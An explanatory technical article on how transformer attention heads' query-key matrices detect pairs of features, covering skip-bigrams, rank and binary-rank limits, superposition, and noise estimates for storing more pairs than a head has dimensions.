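# How attention heads detect pairs of features: skip-bigrams, rank limits and content matching

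## Background: what an attention head computes

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. It moves information from one place in a text to another. Where it takes the information from depends on the attention score, a number it computes for each pair of places by multiplying a vector for one place, a matrix, and a vector for the other. Because the score has this form, the matrix can be read as a list of paired properties. The score rises when one property holds at the first place and its partner holds at the second, for example when the first place has a first name and the second, somewhere earlier, has a surname. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what algorithm a trained network runs, use this reading to explain why a head takes information from the places it does.

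### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. The model first replaces the token at each position in the text with a vector called its embedding, which is one column of a matrix W_E. The embedding is the first value of the residual stream, the vector that a transformer keeps at each position and that every layer reads from and adds to. An attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a small neural network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, another matrix, W_U, converts the vector at each position into a score for each possible next token.

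*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out a widely used notation for what an attention head computes. Most of the small models analyzed in the paper have a model width (d_model, the number of dimensions of the residual stream) of 768. In large models, it can be in the tens of thousands.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the vector at layer 20 is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers at that position. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So it makes sense to look for information along directions in the residual stream rather than in single coordinates.

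### The attention score

Take two positions. The query position is the one whose residual stream vector the head is about to update, and the key position is one it may draw on, either an earlier position or the query position itself. The head has a matrix W_Q that turns the vector at the query position into a query, and a matrix W_K that turns the vector at the key position into a key. Queries and keys are much shorter than the vectors they come from. Their length is the head width, d_head, which was 64 in most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied. The attention score is the dot product of the query and the key:

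score = (W_Q x_query)^T (W_K x_key) = x_query^T W_Q^T W_K x_key = x_query^T W_QK x_key

The last step defines the query-key matrix W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, which is d_model × d_model. The formula no longer contains a separate query and key.

This expression is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other stays fixed. If x_query is the sum of two parts, the score is the sum of the scores that each part would get alone, and the same goes for x_key. So if we can split both vectors into meaningful parts, we can split the score into contributions, one for each combination of a query-side part and a key-side part. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) bases its method for explaining attention in trained models on this fact. Swapping the two vectors generally changes the score, so "A at the query position and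 B at the key position" is a different condition from the reverse.

The rank of W_QK, meaning the number of independent directions in its output, is at most d_head. This is because W_K maps x_key to d_head numbers, and W_Q^T then uses those numbers as weights to combine its d_head columns. With a model width of 768 and a head width of 64, x_key can change along at least 704 independent directions without changing the score, and x_query also has at least 704 such directions. W_Q and W_K together have 98,304 parameters, while an unrestricted 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824.

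Software never builds W_QK, because using the two thin matrices takes fewer multiplications. McCormick's *Patterns and Messages* gives counts for a model width of 4,096 and a head width of 128, the sizes in Meta's Llama 3 8B. Multiplying a vector by the merged matrix takes about 16 million multiplications, compared with about 1 million for the two thin ones. (The counts are for the matrices that carry a head's output, but the shapes are the same.) The merged matrix is a tool for analysis, but it can mislead because it hides the low rank, and the low rank makes it hard to say how many pairs of properties one head can handle.

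The formula leaves out layer normalization and token position. Most models apply layer normalization, which rescales each residual stream vector before a head reads it. Elhage and colleagues show that the neighbouring weights can absorb all of this step except a single scaling factor per vector. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key transformations according to the tokens' positions. Kamath and colleagues point out that the score then depends on information that the residual stream does not contain.

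### Softmax and the OV circuit

A score by itself moves nothing. For each query position the head converts its scores into attention weights, positive numbers that sum to 1, with the softmax function:

weight(query, key) = exp(score(query, key) / √d_head) / Σ_j exp(score(query, j) / √d_head)

The sum in the denominator runs over every position j that the query position may attend to. Dividing by √d_head keeps the scores in a reasonable range. Suppose three positions have scores of 4, 1 and 1 after that division. Their weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. If a fourth position with a score of 4 is added, the first position's weight falls to 0.48, although its own score has not changed. McCormick describes softmax as a competition between tokens because a score matters only relative to the other scores in the same row.

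The head then uses the weights to take an average. Two more matrices, W_V and W_O, transform the vector at each key position, and the head adds the weighted result to the residual stream at the query position:

output at the query position = Σ_key weight(query, key) · W_O W_V x_key

The product W_O W_V is the OV circuit, which determines what a head copies from an attended position. Its rank also cannot exceed d_head. The query vector enters this formula only through the attention weights, so W_QK determines which positions the head copies from, separately from what the OV circuit copies. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this split with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record all the attention weights, then runs again with those weights frozen. If the model has only attention layers and we ignore layer normalization, the second run is linear. The difficult part of attention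 is how the weights are computed, starting with the score.

### Features and superposition

To split a residual stream vector into meaningful parts one needs to know what the parts are. The usual answer is features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction, its feature vector: "this token is a first name", say, or "this passage is in French". If several features are active at one position, the residual stream there is roughly a weighted sum of their feature vectors,

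x ≈ a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + …

where a_i measures how strongly feature i is active. The best-known evidence for this picture comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make the case for it and admit that a satisfactory definition of "feature" is hard to give.

If all feature vectors were orthogonal, 768 dimensions would hold 768 features, and a dot product with f_i would recover a_i exactly. Models seem to need more room than that. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the residual stream. The superposition hypothesis is that the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using feature vectors that are only nearly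 orthogonal.

Two random unit vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal. If we rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis, their dot product is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the dot product is therefore 1/√d, which is about 0.036 for d = 768 and about 0.016 for d = 4,096.

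The number of such vectors that fit depends heavily on how much overlap is allowed. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have a dot product beyond ±ε with probability at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). Summing this bound over all pairs shows that about exp(dε²/4) vectors can fit with no pair over the limit. In 768 dimensions, that is roughly 2,000 vectors for ε = 0.2 and roughly 30 million for ε = 0.3. For ε = 0.1, this argument guarantees only about seven, far fewer than the 768 vectors in an orthogonal set. The guaranteed number grows exponentially with dimension, but at realistic widths it exceeds the dimension only when the tolerance is fairly loose.

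Superposition causes interference, the unwanted contribution from feature vectors that are not exactly orthogonal. The dot product of x with f_i is now a_i plus a small error for every other active feature. These errors have random signs and partly cancel, so k other features, each active at strength 1, add noise of about √k/√d. In 768 dimensions, 20 such features add noise of about 0.16 against a signal of 1, which is tolerable. With 768 of them active, the noise is as large as the signal. Interference depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many are stored, so superposition suits features that are sparse, meaning absent from most positions.

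Elhage and colleagues showed in their 2022 paper that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. A purely linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at its output, a function that sets negative values to zero, did the same when most features were active most of the time. As the features became sparser, it packed in more of them, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in more complicated shapes. The ReLU helps because it can remove small errors. An attention score has no such filter, so the interference goes straight into the sum before softmax is applied.

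These were toy networks, and the paper says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The idea has still become a common working assumption. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) says that researchers increasingly regard superposition as key to the efficiency of large models. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a serious obstacle to interpreting large models.

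### From skip-trigrams to feature pairs

W_QK was first read as a list of token pairs. In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues studied the simplest transformer with attention, which has one attention layer and no MLP layers. Its equations multiply out to a sum in which one term, W_U W_E, involves no attention and predicts the next token from the current one alone. This term works as a table of bigrams, or two-token sequences, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Each head adds another term, which consists of two tables.

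At each position, the heads of such a model receive the embedding of a single token, plus positional information that the tables leave out. Substituting embeddings into the score formula gives the first table, W_E^T W_QK W_E, which has a row for every possible query token and a column for every possible key token. Each entry is the score for that pair of tokens. The second table, W_U W_O W_V W_E, lists how much attending to a given key token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

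Together, the tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which consist of a key token, a gap of any length, then the query token and the output token. In one of their examples, "keep … in mind", the head attends from "in" back to an earlier "keep" and raises the probability of "mind". Other examples come from how models split text. The name "Ralph" is one token when a space precedes it, but is often split into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Some heads learned to attend from "R" back to an earlier whole "Ralph" and predict "alph".

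The query-key part of the head checks only the first two members of the trigram. Suppose one head supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its first table has high scores for "keep" with "in" and for "keep" with "at", and its second table raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep". The head then also has to support "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because each table entry involves only two tokens. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this type. W_QK therefore detects a skip-bigram, two items in order with any gap between them, here "keep … in". The list of scores is exact in this small model, but it doesn't fully describe where the head attends, because attention also depends on the softmax.

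Beyond the first layer, a table over tokens is no longer enough, because the residual stream at the word "bank" may also hold the paragraph's topic, the word's grammatical role and whatever earlier heads have copied there. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024), in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, therefore replaced tokens with features. Their unit is the "skip feature-bigram", or feature pair for short, which consists of one feature at the query position and one at the key position. In their idealised task, the head's score for a given list of feature pairs must equal the number of listed pairs present at the two positions, up to a small error.

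One of their examples is "if the query is a first name, then the key should be a surname". When an article that has already mentioned Curie reaches "Marie", a head with this pair gives the earlier "Curie" a high score, and it does the same for names in any other article. A token table would need a separate entry for every combination of first name and surname. Token pairs are a special case of feature pairs, since a feature can represent the property "this token is *keep*".

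Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni published this as a lightly edited version of private notes, and they suggest only that the task might capture a large part of what the query-key half of a head does. They also leave open whether superposition is the right description of transformer activations. The later paper by Hänni and colleagues grew out of the notes' section on MLP layers, not the one on attention. Evidence from a trained model comes from Kamath and colleagues, who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They traced the scores of certain heads mainly to one such combination, which pairs features for "first name" at the query position with features for "title preceding name" at the key position. The title features are active on words like "Aunt" or "Mr."

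## The query-key matrix as a list of feature pairs

A single feature pair is easy to build into a query-key matrix by hand. Suppose the feature vectors f_1, f_2, … have length 1 and are exactly orthogonal, and each feature has strength 1 at positions where it is present and 0 where it is absent. The dot product f_i · x is then 1 if the vector x contains feature i and 0 if it doesn't.

### One pair is one rank-one term

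Write (i, j) for the pair with feature i at the query position and feature j at the key position. To detect it, let W_QK be the outer product f_i f_j^T, a d_model × d_model matrix in which the entry at row a and column b is the a-th coordinate of f_i times the b-th coordinate of f_j. The score becomes

score = x_query^T f_i f_j^T x_key = (x_query · f_i)(f_j · x_key)

One factor depends only on the query position and the other only on the key position. Their product is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so the score is a logical AND. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* gives the example of a type of pet at the query position and a type of furniture at the key position. With that pair in the matrix, the score is 1 when the query is "cat" and the key is an earlier "sofa". The score is 0 if the key is "carrot" instead. It is also 0 when the query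 is "sofa" and the key is "cat", because the order matters.

Computing an AND of two features at the same position requires a nonlinear function, such as the ReLU in an MLP layer. The attention score can compute an AND of features at two different positions without one, because it already multiplies something computed at one position by something computed at the other.

The matrix f_i f_j^T has rank one, since its output is always a multiple of f_i. The head's weights store it with f_i as one row of W_Q and f_j as the matching row of W_K. One coordinate of the query then indicates whether feature i is present, and the same coordinate of the key indicates whether feature j is present. So a single pair uses one of the head's d_head dimensions.

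*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) uses a detector of this kind as a training target. Its "teacher" head should give a large attention value only when one chosen query feature and one chosen key feature are both present. In the paper's theoretical analysis, the query and key sides can have separate sets of features, which does not change the formula above.

The rank-one term computes an AND only when the feature values are 0 and 1. If features have graded strengths, a strength of 3 at the query position and 0.5 at the key position gives a score of 1.5, which is higher than the score of 1 from two features of strength 1. A strong feature on one side can therefore make up for a weak one on the other, though the score is still 0 if either feature is absent. If strengths can be negative, two negative values produce a positive score. With values of +1 and −1, the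 same term tests for agreement, giving +1 when the two sides match and −1 when they differ.

### Adding terms makes the score a count

To detect several pairs, add their terms. For a set B of pairs,

W_QK = Σ_(i,j)∈B f_i f_j^T

score = Σ_(i,j)∈B (x_query · f_i)(f_j · x_key)

Each term is 1 if its pair is present and 0 if it isn't, so the score is the number of pairs in B that are present. It can exceed 1 because a position usually has several features at once. Another example pair in the notes has a solemn paragraph before the query position and a paragraph about statistical mechanics before the key position. If B contains this pair and the pet–furniture pair, the score for a query at "cat" in a solemn paragraph is 2 when the key is "sofa" in a paragraph about statistical mechanics, and 1 when the key is "sofa" in a cookbook.

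Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni's task requires the score for every pair of query and key positions to equal this count, up to a small error. The matrix W_QK that produces the score must have rank at most d_head. They use the vectors after layer normalization and assume that each position has at most a constant number of features present. If the features are orthogonal, we can require the error to be zero.

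The notes put the key on the left of the bilinear form and define W_QK as W_K^T W_Q, the transpose of the matrix used here. Their summary puts the key feature first in each pair, but their detailed definition doesn't keep to this order. Here the query is on the left, so the query feature always comes first in (i, j). The choice doesn't affect capacity, because a matrix and its transpose have the same rank.

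### Rank is not the number of pairs

A head of width 64 can detect more than 64 feature pairs if the sum of their rank-one terms can be rewritten as a sum of 64 or fewer.

We can write B as a table M with a row for each query feature and a column for each key feature, where an entry is 1 if the pair is in B and 0 otherwise. When only feature i is active at the query position and only feature j at the key position, the score is f_i^T W_QK f_j. An exact solution must make this equal M[i, j] for every pair. If we choose coordinates so that the feature vectors are the axes, W_QK restricted to the features is M. So the exact task has a solution if and only if the rank of M is at most d_head.

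Take a model width of 4, a head width of 2, and the features "cat" (1), "dog" (2), "sofa" (3) and "chair" (4). Let B contain the four pairs that have an animal at the query position and a piece of furniture at the key position, so B = {1, 2} × {3, 4}. These weights detect all four:

```
W_Q = [ 1 1 0 0 ]      W_K = [ 0 0 1 1 ]
      [ 0 0 0 0 ]            [ 0 0 0 0 ]

W_QK = W_Q^T W_K = [ 0 0 1 1 ]
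                   [ 0 0 1 1 ]
                   [ 0 0 0 0 ]
                   [ 0 0 0 0 ]
```

The four ones in W_QK are the four pairs, but the matrix has rank 1 because the terms factor:

f_1 f_3^T + f_1 f_4^T + f_2 f_3^T + f_2 f_4^T = (f_1 + f_2)(f_3 + f_4)^T

The vector f_1 + f_2 works as a direction for "pet" and f_3 + f_4 as one for "furniture", so four pairs of specific features become one pair of categories. The score still equals the number of listed pairs present. If "cat" and "dog" are both active at the query position and "sofa" is active at the key position, two listed pairs are present and the score is 2 × 1 = 2. The head's second dimension is still free and could hold another pair, such as "sofa" at the query position with "cat" at the key position.

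Now let B = {(1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3)}, so that each of three features should find itself. Restricted to those features, the table is

```
M = [ 1 0 0 ]
    [ 0 1 0 ]
    [ 0 0 1 ]
```

This list has one pair fewer, but its rank is 3, so a head of width 2 cannot detect it exactly. Let q_1, q_2 and q_3 be the two-dimensional queries for the three features, and k_1, k_2 and k_3 the keys. Since q_1 · k_1 = 1 and q_2 · k_1 = 0, q_1 is not a multiple of q_2. Neither vector is zero, so q_3, like every vector in the plane, is a combination αq_1 + βq_2. But α = 0 because q_3 · k_1 = 0, and β = 0 because q_3 · k_2 = 0. So q_3 is the zero vector, and q_3 · k_3 is 0 instead of the required 1.

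The difference becomes much larger with more features. Here are some lists that one could draw up for 100 features, with the number of pairs in each and the smallest head width that detects them exactly:

| Which key features count for each query feature | Pairs | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 features | 10,000 | 1 |
| Features in its own category (ten categories of ten) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Features later than it in a fixed order | 4,950 | 99 |
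| Only itself | 100 | 100 |
| Every feature except itself | 9,900 | 100 |

Leaving pairs out can increase the number of dimensions a head needs. For 100 features, the full list of 10,000 pairs needs one dimension, but excluding the 100 pairs of a feature with itself raises that to 100, more than a head of width 64 has.

### Splitting a list into blocks

The factoring in the pet–furniture example works whenever B pairs every query feature in one group with every key feature in another. If we draw B as a graph, with query features on the left, key features on the right and a line joining each pair, these two groups and the lines between them form a complete bipartite block. The pairs in the block add up to a single rank-one term, the sum of the query feature vectors times the transposed sum of the key feature vectors.

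If the edges of the graph split into at most d_head complete bipartite blocks, the head can detect B exactly. Each block uses one dimension of the head. For that dimension, the row of W_Q is the sum of the block's query feature vectors, and the row of W_K is the sum of its key feature vectors. A feature that belongs to several blocks appears in several rows.

The blocks may share features but not pairs. Take the seven pairs in this table:

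```
[ 1 1 0 ]
[ 1 1 1 ]
[ 0 1 1 ]
```

The blocks {1, 2} × {1, 2} and {2, 3} × {2, 3} cover all the listed pairs, so a head of width 2 can give each one a positive score. But both blocks contain the pair (2, 2), so it scores 2 instead of the required 1. The table has rank 3, so a correct count requires a head of width 3.

Mathematicians call the smallest number of non-overlapping blocks that make up a table of zeros and ones its binary rank (Parnas, 2026, *Mathematical and computational perspectives on the Boolean and binary rank*). Each block adds at most 1 to the ordinary rank, so the ordinary rank never exceeds the binary rank. The two are equal whenever the ordinary rank is 1 or 2, so for a head of width 2 the block condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Gaussian elimination finds the ordinary rank quickly, but finding the binary rank is NP-hard, and no known method is fast on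 all large tables. Confirming that a list fits into a head may therefore be easy even when finding its shortest description in blocks is very hard.

From rank 3 upwards, a list can fit into a head that has fewer dimensions than the list has blocks. Parnas and Shraibman (2025), in *A Study of the Binary and Boolean Rank of Matrices*, identify the smallest case, a 4 × 4 table with two ones in each row, shifted by one place from row to row. We can read it as a head that attends from a season to the same season or the next one:

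```
                       key
              spring summer autumn winter
query spring     1      1      0      0
      summer     0      1      1      0
      autumn     0      0      1      1
      winter     1      0      0      1
```

This list needs four blocks. No block can contain both spring–spring and summer–summer, for instance, because it would also have to contain summer–spring, which isn't on the list. The same goes for any two of the four same-season pairs, so each needs a block of its own. But the winter row equals the spring row minus the summer row plus the autumn row, so the rank is only 3, and a head of width 3 can detect all eight pairs exactly:

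```
dimension   row of W_Q          row of W_K
1           spring + winter     spring + summer
2           summer − winter     summer + autumn
3           autumn + winter     autumn + winter
```

The minus sign saves a dimension. When the query is "winter" and the key is "summer", the first dimension contributes +1 and the second −1, so the score is 0, as it should be. Someone reading this head one dimension at a time would find both a bonus and a penalty for this pair, though neither is on the list. Only the sum over dimensions gives the right table.

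How much a head can save this way is only partly known. Parnas and Shraibman show that a table of rank 3 needs at most four blocks and a table of rank 4 at most six. Parnas's later paper, *On the Binary Rank of Matrices with Constant Real Rank* (2026), extends the tight bounds to rank 5 and proves that a table of rank d needs at most about √(d·2^d) blocks. At d = 64 this is about 34 billion, so the bound is too loose to be of much use for a head of ordinary size.

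### Lists without structure

A head can represent any list of d_head pairs, because each pair can have its own dimension. A longer list fits only if its pairs share features in a way that keeps the rank of the query-key matrix at or below d_head. When no two pairs have a feature in common, the rank equals the number of pairs, so a head of width 64 can represent at most 64 of them.

Random lists are only slightly better. If we draw pairs at random from 768 orthogonal features, a few will share a query feature or a key feature, and two such pairs form a single block. This is rare, so the rank of the list typically reaches 64 at about 70 pairs. For lists without structure, the exact method therefore works only up to about d_head pairs, or about 0.01% of the 589,824 possible pairs.

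The limit allows many more pairs when only one side of the list has many different features. All the pairs with the same query feature form one block, however many key features they involve. If B uses at most 64 query features, it therefore fits into a head of width 64 regardless of which key features they are paired with, and it can contain up to 64 × 768 = 49,152 pairs. The same is true if B uses at most 64 key features, however many query features it has.

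These counts hold as long as the features are linearly independent, meaning that no feature vector is a linear combination of the others, even if they are not orthogonal. For each feature, there is then a vector whose dot product is 1 with that feature and 0 with all the others, and W_Q and W_K can use these vectors in place of the feature vectors. The argument fails when there are more features than dimensions in the residual stream.

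Real heads are far from detecting a single block. In *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, O'Desky (2026) examined 9,512 heads from fourteen language models, with head widths (d_head) of 64, 80 or 128, and measured each head's effective rank with the participation ratio, (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴. Here the σ are the singular values of the query-key matrix, which measure its strength along different directions. The ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and d_head for a matrix that is equally strong in d_head directions. The median over all the heads was 48.5, and fewer than 1% were below 2.

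The participation ratio is a poor guide to the number of blocks because large blocks dominate it. A head with one block of ten by ten features and 63 separate pairs uses all 64 of its dimensions, but its ratio is only about 2.6. A high ratio also doesn't show that the head has learned a list of pairs, since a product of two random matrices spreads its strength over many directions too. O'Desky also cautions that such measures do not identify what a head computes.

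A small experiment in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the limit. The researchers trained single attention heads to find one item among 16. In one version of the task, each item had two properties, encoded as r_1 and r_2 numbers respectively, with each number either +1 or −1. The query carried the same numbers as the target item, but along different directions, and the head had to attend to that item and report its label. In another version, the numbers came from a normal distribution.

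The natural list for this task pairs each number at the query position with its counterpart at the key position. It has r_1 + r_2 pairs and no two of them share a feature, so an exact solution needs r_1 + r_2 dimensions. To see what the heads had learned, Lee and colleagues computed a table like M, in which each entry gives how strongly one query-side number interacts with one key-side number. When r_1 + r_2 was at most d_head, the table had a strong diagonal, so the head compared each number with its counterpart. When r_1 + r_2 was larger, entries appeared off the diagonal and the head mixed different numbers.

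In the +1/−1 version, the heads still chose the right label 99% of the time despite the mixing, with up to 12 numbers at width 8 and up to 24 at width 16. With normally distributed numbers, accuracy fell to about 85% at width 8 but stayed at 99% at width 16. A head doesn't need an exact count to find the right position, and it can store many more pairs than it has dimensions if its scores can be slightly wrong.

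## Storing more pairs than the head has dimensions

The exact method fails for long lists without structure and for features in superposition. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni deal with both problems by allowing a small error in every score. The score should be close to 0 when no listed pair is present, close to 1 when one is, and close to 2 when two are. They describe two ways to set W_QK under this weaker requirement, one that works for any list of pairs and one that needs a list that splits into large blocks.

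Both constructions assume that there are more features than dimensions and that each feature has a random unit vector, so the dot product of two different feature vectors is about 1/√d_model in size, with a random sign. Features still have strength 1 or 0, and only a few are active at any position. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) uses the same facts about random vectors when it treats weight matrices as memories made of outer products, but it assumes the width is large enough that the errors from these nonzero dot products don't matter. Here we want to know how large those errors are, so we need to add them up.

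### One term per pair, then a random projection

The construction for arbitrary lists starts from the same sum as the exact one, with a rank-one term for every pair in B:

Ŵ = Σ_(i,j)∈B f_i f_j^T

With 1,000 random pairs and a model width of 768, this matrix has rank 768, so it does not fit into a head of width 64. To lower the rank, choose a random subspace with d_head dimensions. Let P be the projection onto it, which keeps the part of a vector that lies inside the subspace and removes the rest. Then scale P up and multiply:

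R = (d_model / d_head) P

W_QK = R Ŵ = Σ_(i,j)∈B (R f_i) f_j^T

Every output of W_QK lies in the subspace, so the rank is at most d_head, however many pairs B contains.

Only W_K has to depend on the list of pairs. W_Q compresses the query vector from 768 numbers to 64, and it can use the same random projection for every list. W_K maps each key feature to the sum of the compressed vectors of its query partners, multiplied by d_model/d_head. If "cat" is the only query partner of "sofa", the key for "sofa" is 12 times the compressed vector for "cat".

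Now suppose that the pair (i, j) is present. Its own term contributes

(f_i · R f_i)(f_j · f_j) ≈ 1

The second factor is exactly 1. In the first, the projection keeps on average d_head/d_model, here one twelfth, of the squared length of f_i, and the scaling by 12 restores it. The fraction kept varies between feature vectors, with a standard deviation of about 17% of its mean at these widths, so a typical listed pair scores between 0.83 and 1.17 even if nothing else interferes.

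### Interference from absent pairs

Each of the other terms in the sum adds a small error. Take a query vector u and a key vector v that each contain a single feature, and suppose that neither feature appears anywhere in the list. The term for a listed pair (i, j) is then

(u · R f_i)(f_j · v)

The factor f_j · v is a dot product of two random unit vectors, so its typical size is 1/√d_model. The other factor is the dot product of R f_i with u. Projection shrinks f_i to length √(d_head/d_model), and scaling then multiplies that by d_model/d_head, so R f_i has length √(d_model/d_head), or about 3.5. Its dot product with u is therefore about 1/√d_head. Multiplying the two factors gives a typical error of 1/√(d_model · d_head) for each term, or 0.0045 at our widths.

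These errors have random signs, so |B| of them add up to √|B| times the size of one. If a features are active at the query position and b at the key position, every combination of a query feature and a key feature contributes its own errors, and there are a·b combinations:

noise ≈ √( a b |B| / (d_model · d_head) )

A listed pair can also be half present. Suppose the query is "cat" and the key is "carrot". In the term for "cat" and "sofa", the query-side factor is about 1 and the key-side factor is 1/√d_model, so the error is 0.036. If the query is "teapot" and the key is "sofa", the query-side factor has its usual size of 1/√d_head and the key-side factor is 1, so the error is 0.125. The two errors differ because the projection is applied on only one side. Both are far larger than the 0.0045 error from a pair that is completely absent.

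Half-present pairs limit how many pairs can share a feature. If "sofa" is the partner of k query features, a query with none of them still gets k errors of size 1/√d_head, which add up to √(k/d_head). This total is as large as the signal when k = d_head, so Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni require each feature to appear in at most about d_head pairs. A random list of pairs drawn from a very large number of features meets this condition because each feature appears in only a few pairs.

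If a and b stay fixed while the widths grow, the noise stays below the signal as long as |B| is at most about d_model · d_head, up to logarithmic factors. For our head that product is 49,152, half the number of parameters in W_Q and W_K together. The exact method could store only about 70 random pairs.

The logarithmic factors come from requiring a small error on every combination of features. With 10,000 features, there are 100 million combinations of one query feature and one key feature. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of 100 million is about 5.7 times the typical size. To keep the largest error below 0.5, the typical error from absent pairs would have to be below 0.09, which allows about 380 pairs.

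### Worked numbers for a head of width 64

The table gives the noise for a model width of 768 and a head width of 64, when all listed pairs are completely absent. A listed pair that is present should score about 1. The sum of 64 terms already has rank 64, so it needs no projection. Each term then adds an error of 1/d_model, and the total error is √(a b |B|)/d_model.

| Construction | Pairs | Noise, one active feature per side | Noise, ten active features per side |
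|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, no projection | 64 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Sum with random projection | 1,000 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| Sum with random projection | 5,000 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Sum with random projection | 49,152 | 1.0 | 10 |

With 1,000 pairs and one active feature per side, the head works reasonably well. If we count a pair as detected when its score is above 0.5, a key feature that is not on the list causes a false detection about 0.02% of the time. If the key feature is on the list but its partner is absent from the query, the half-present term raises the noise to 0.19 and the false detection rate to about 0.4%. Among 1,000 earlier positions, a tenth of them with a listed key feature, we expect about 0.6 false detections per query. The head also misses about 1% of the listed pairs, mostly because the projection happened to keep too little of the query feature. The head can thus store 1,000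 pairs instead of 64, with occasional mistakes.

With ten active features per side, detection fails because the noise is 1.4 against a signal of 1. More than a third of the positions without any listed pair would score above 0.5. Layer normalization doesn't help, since rescaling a vector shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor. Half-present pairs also cause errors. One listed key feature at the key position, combined with ten unrelated query features, is enough alone to give an error of √(10/64), or 0.40, even if the list is short.

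A head that stores only 64 pairs works much better with ten active features. Its noise from absent pairs is 0.10, and a half-present pair adds an error of about 0.11 on either side. To get the projected sum back to the 0.14 it had with one active feature per side, we would have to cut its list from 1,000 pairs to 10, which is fewer than the head has dimensions.

We can find where the approximate method starts to pay by solving the noise formula for the number of pairs. If the head can tolerate noise of size σ, then

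|B| / d_head ≈ σ² d_model / (a b)

The left side is the number of pairs per dimension of the head, and the method stores more pairs than the plain sum only if this number is above 1. For σ = 0.14, this requires a model width above about 50 with one active feature per side, and about 5,000 with ten. In Llama 3 8B, which has a model width of 4,096 and a head dimension of 128, a head would hold about 107 pairs with ten active features per side, compared with 128 for the plain sum.

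The asymptotic claim describes what happens when the widths grow and the number of active features stays the same, so it can be right and still be of little use for estimating a particular model's capacity. In a model of ordinary size, the product a·b can easily cancel the whole advantage, because ten active features per side divide the capacity by 100.

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni also acknowledge that their bounds tend to have bad constant or logarithmic factors, and that they found high interference at widths in the hundreds in rough calculations and experiments. They hope that trained networks learn similar algorithms with much better constants, and offer their constructions as a guide to what is possible in large models.

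A random projection doesn't depend on the list of pairs, so it discards useful and useless directions alike. The head could instead use the best rank-d_head approximation to Ŵ, which comes from the singular value decomposition of Ŵ and also treats the query and key sides equally. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni think this gains only a constant factor, but they can't prove it. If the singular values of Ŵ are spread out like those of a random matrix, the best approximation roughly halves the noise-to-signal ratio at our widths. For 1,000 pairs and ten active features per side, the ratio would still be about 0.7.

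The assumption of random signs may be a bigger weakness than the constants. Suppose the vector at the query position has a positive overlap of 0.03 with every query feature on the list, perhaps because they all belong to the same topic, and the same holds on the key side. Each term then contributes about 0.0009 with the same sign, and 1,000 terms add up to 0.9. The total is this large because the errors no longer cancel, even though an overlap of 0.03 is slightly less than two random vectors typically have. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni mention evidence that feature vectors in real models are arranged with more structure than random vectors would be. Training might use such structure to reduce interference, but the estimates above do not cover it.

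### Pairs that form blocks

The construction for structured lists avoids the projection. It takes up the complete bipartite blocks of the exact method, in which every query feature from a group Q goes with every key feature from a group K. A block still needs only one rank-one term when the features are in superposition:

(Σ_i∈Q f_i)(Σ_j∈K f_j)^T

When the query position contains no feature from Q and the key position none from K, the query-side factor is a sum of |Q| small dot products, with a typical size of √(|Q|/d_model). The key-side factor is about √(|K|/d_model). The block therefore contributes an error of √(|Q||K|)/d_model. For d_head blocks of equal size, with one active feature on each side, the total is

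noise ≈ √(d_head |Q| |K|) / d_model = √|B| / d_model

Without a projection, the plain sum has the same noise for a list of the same length. Projecting an unstructured list to rank d_head multiplies its noise by √(d_model/d_head), about 3.5 here. A list of d_head blocks already has a low enough rank, so it avoids this increase.

The noise equals the signal when |B| = d_model². If the blocks are square, each side of a block then has d_model/√d_head features. For our head this means 64 blocks of 96 by 96, or 589,824 pairs, with up to 6,144 features on each side of the pairs. As with the earlier limit, detection breaks down at this point, and a usable list is much shorter. With blocks of 14 by 14, the head holds 12,544 pairs and the noise is 0.15, which is about 12 times as many pairs as an unstructured list allows at nearly the same noise.

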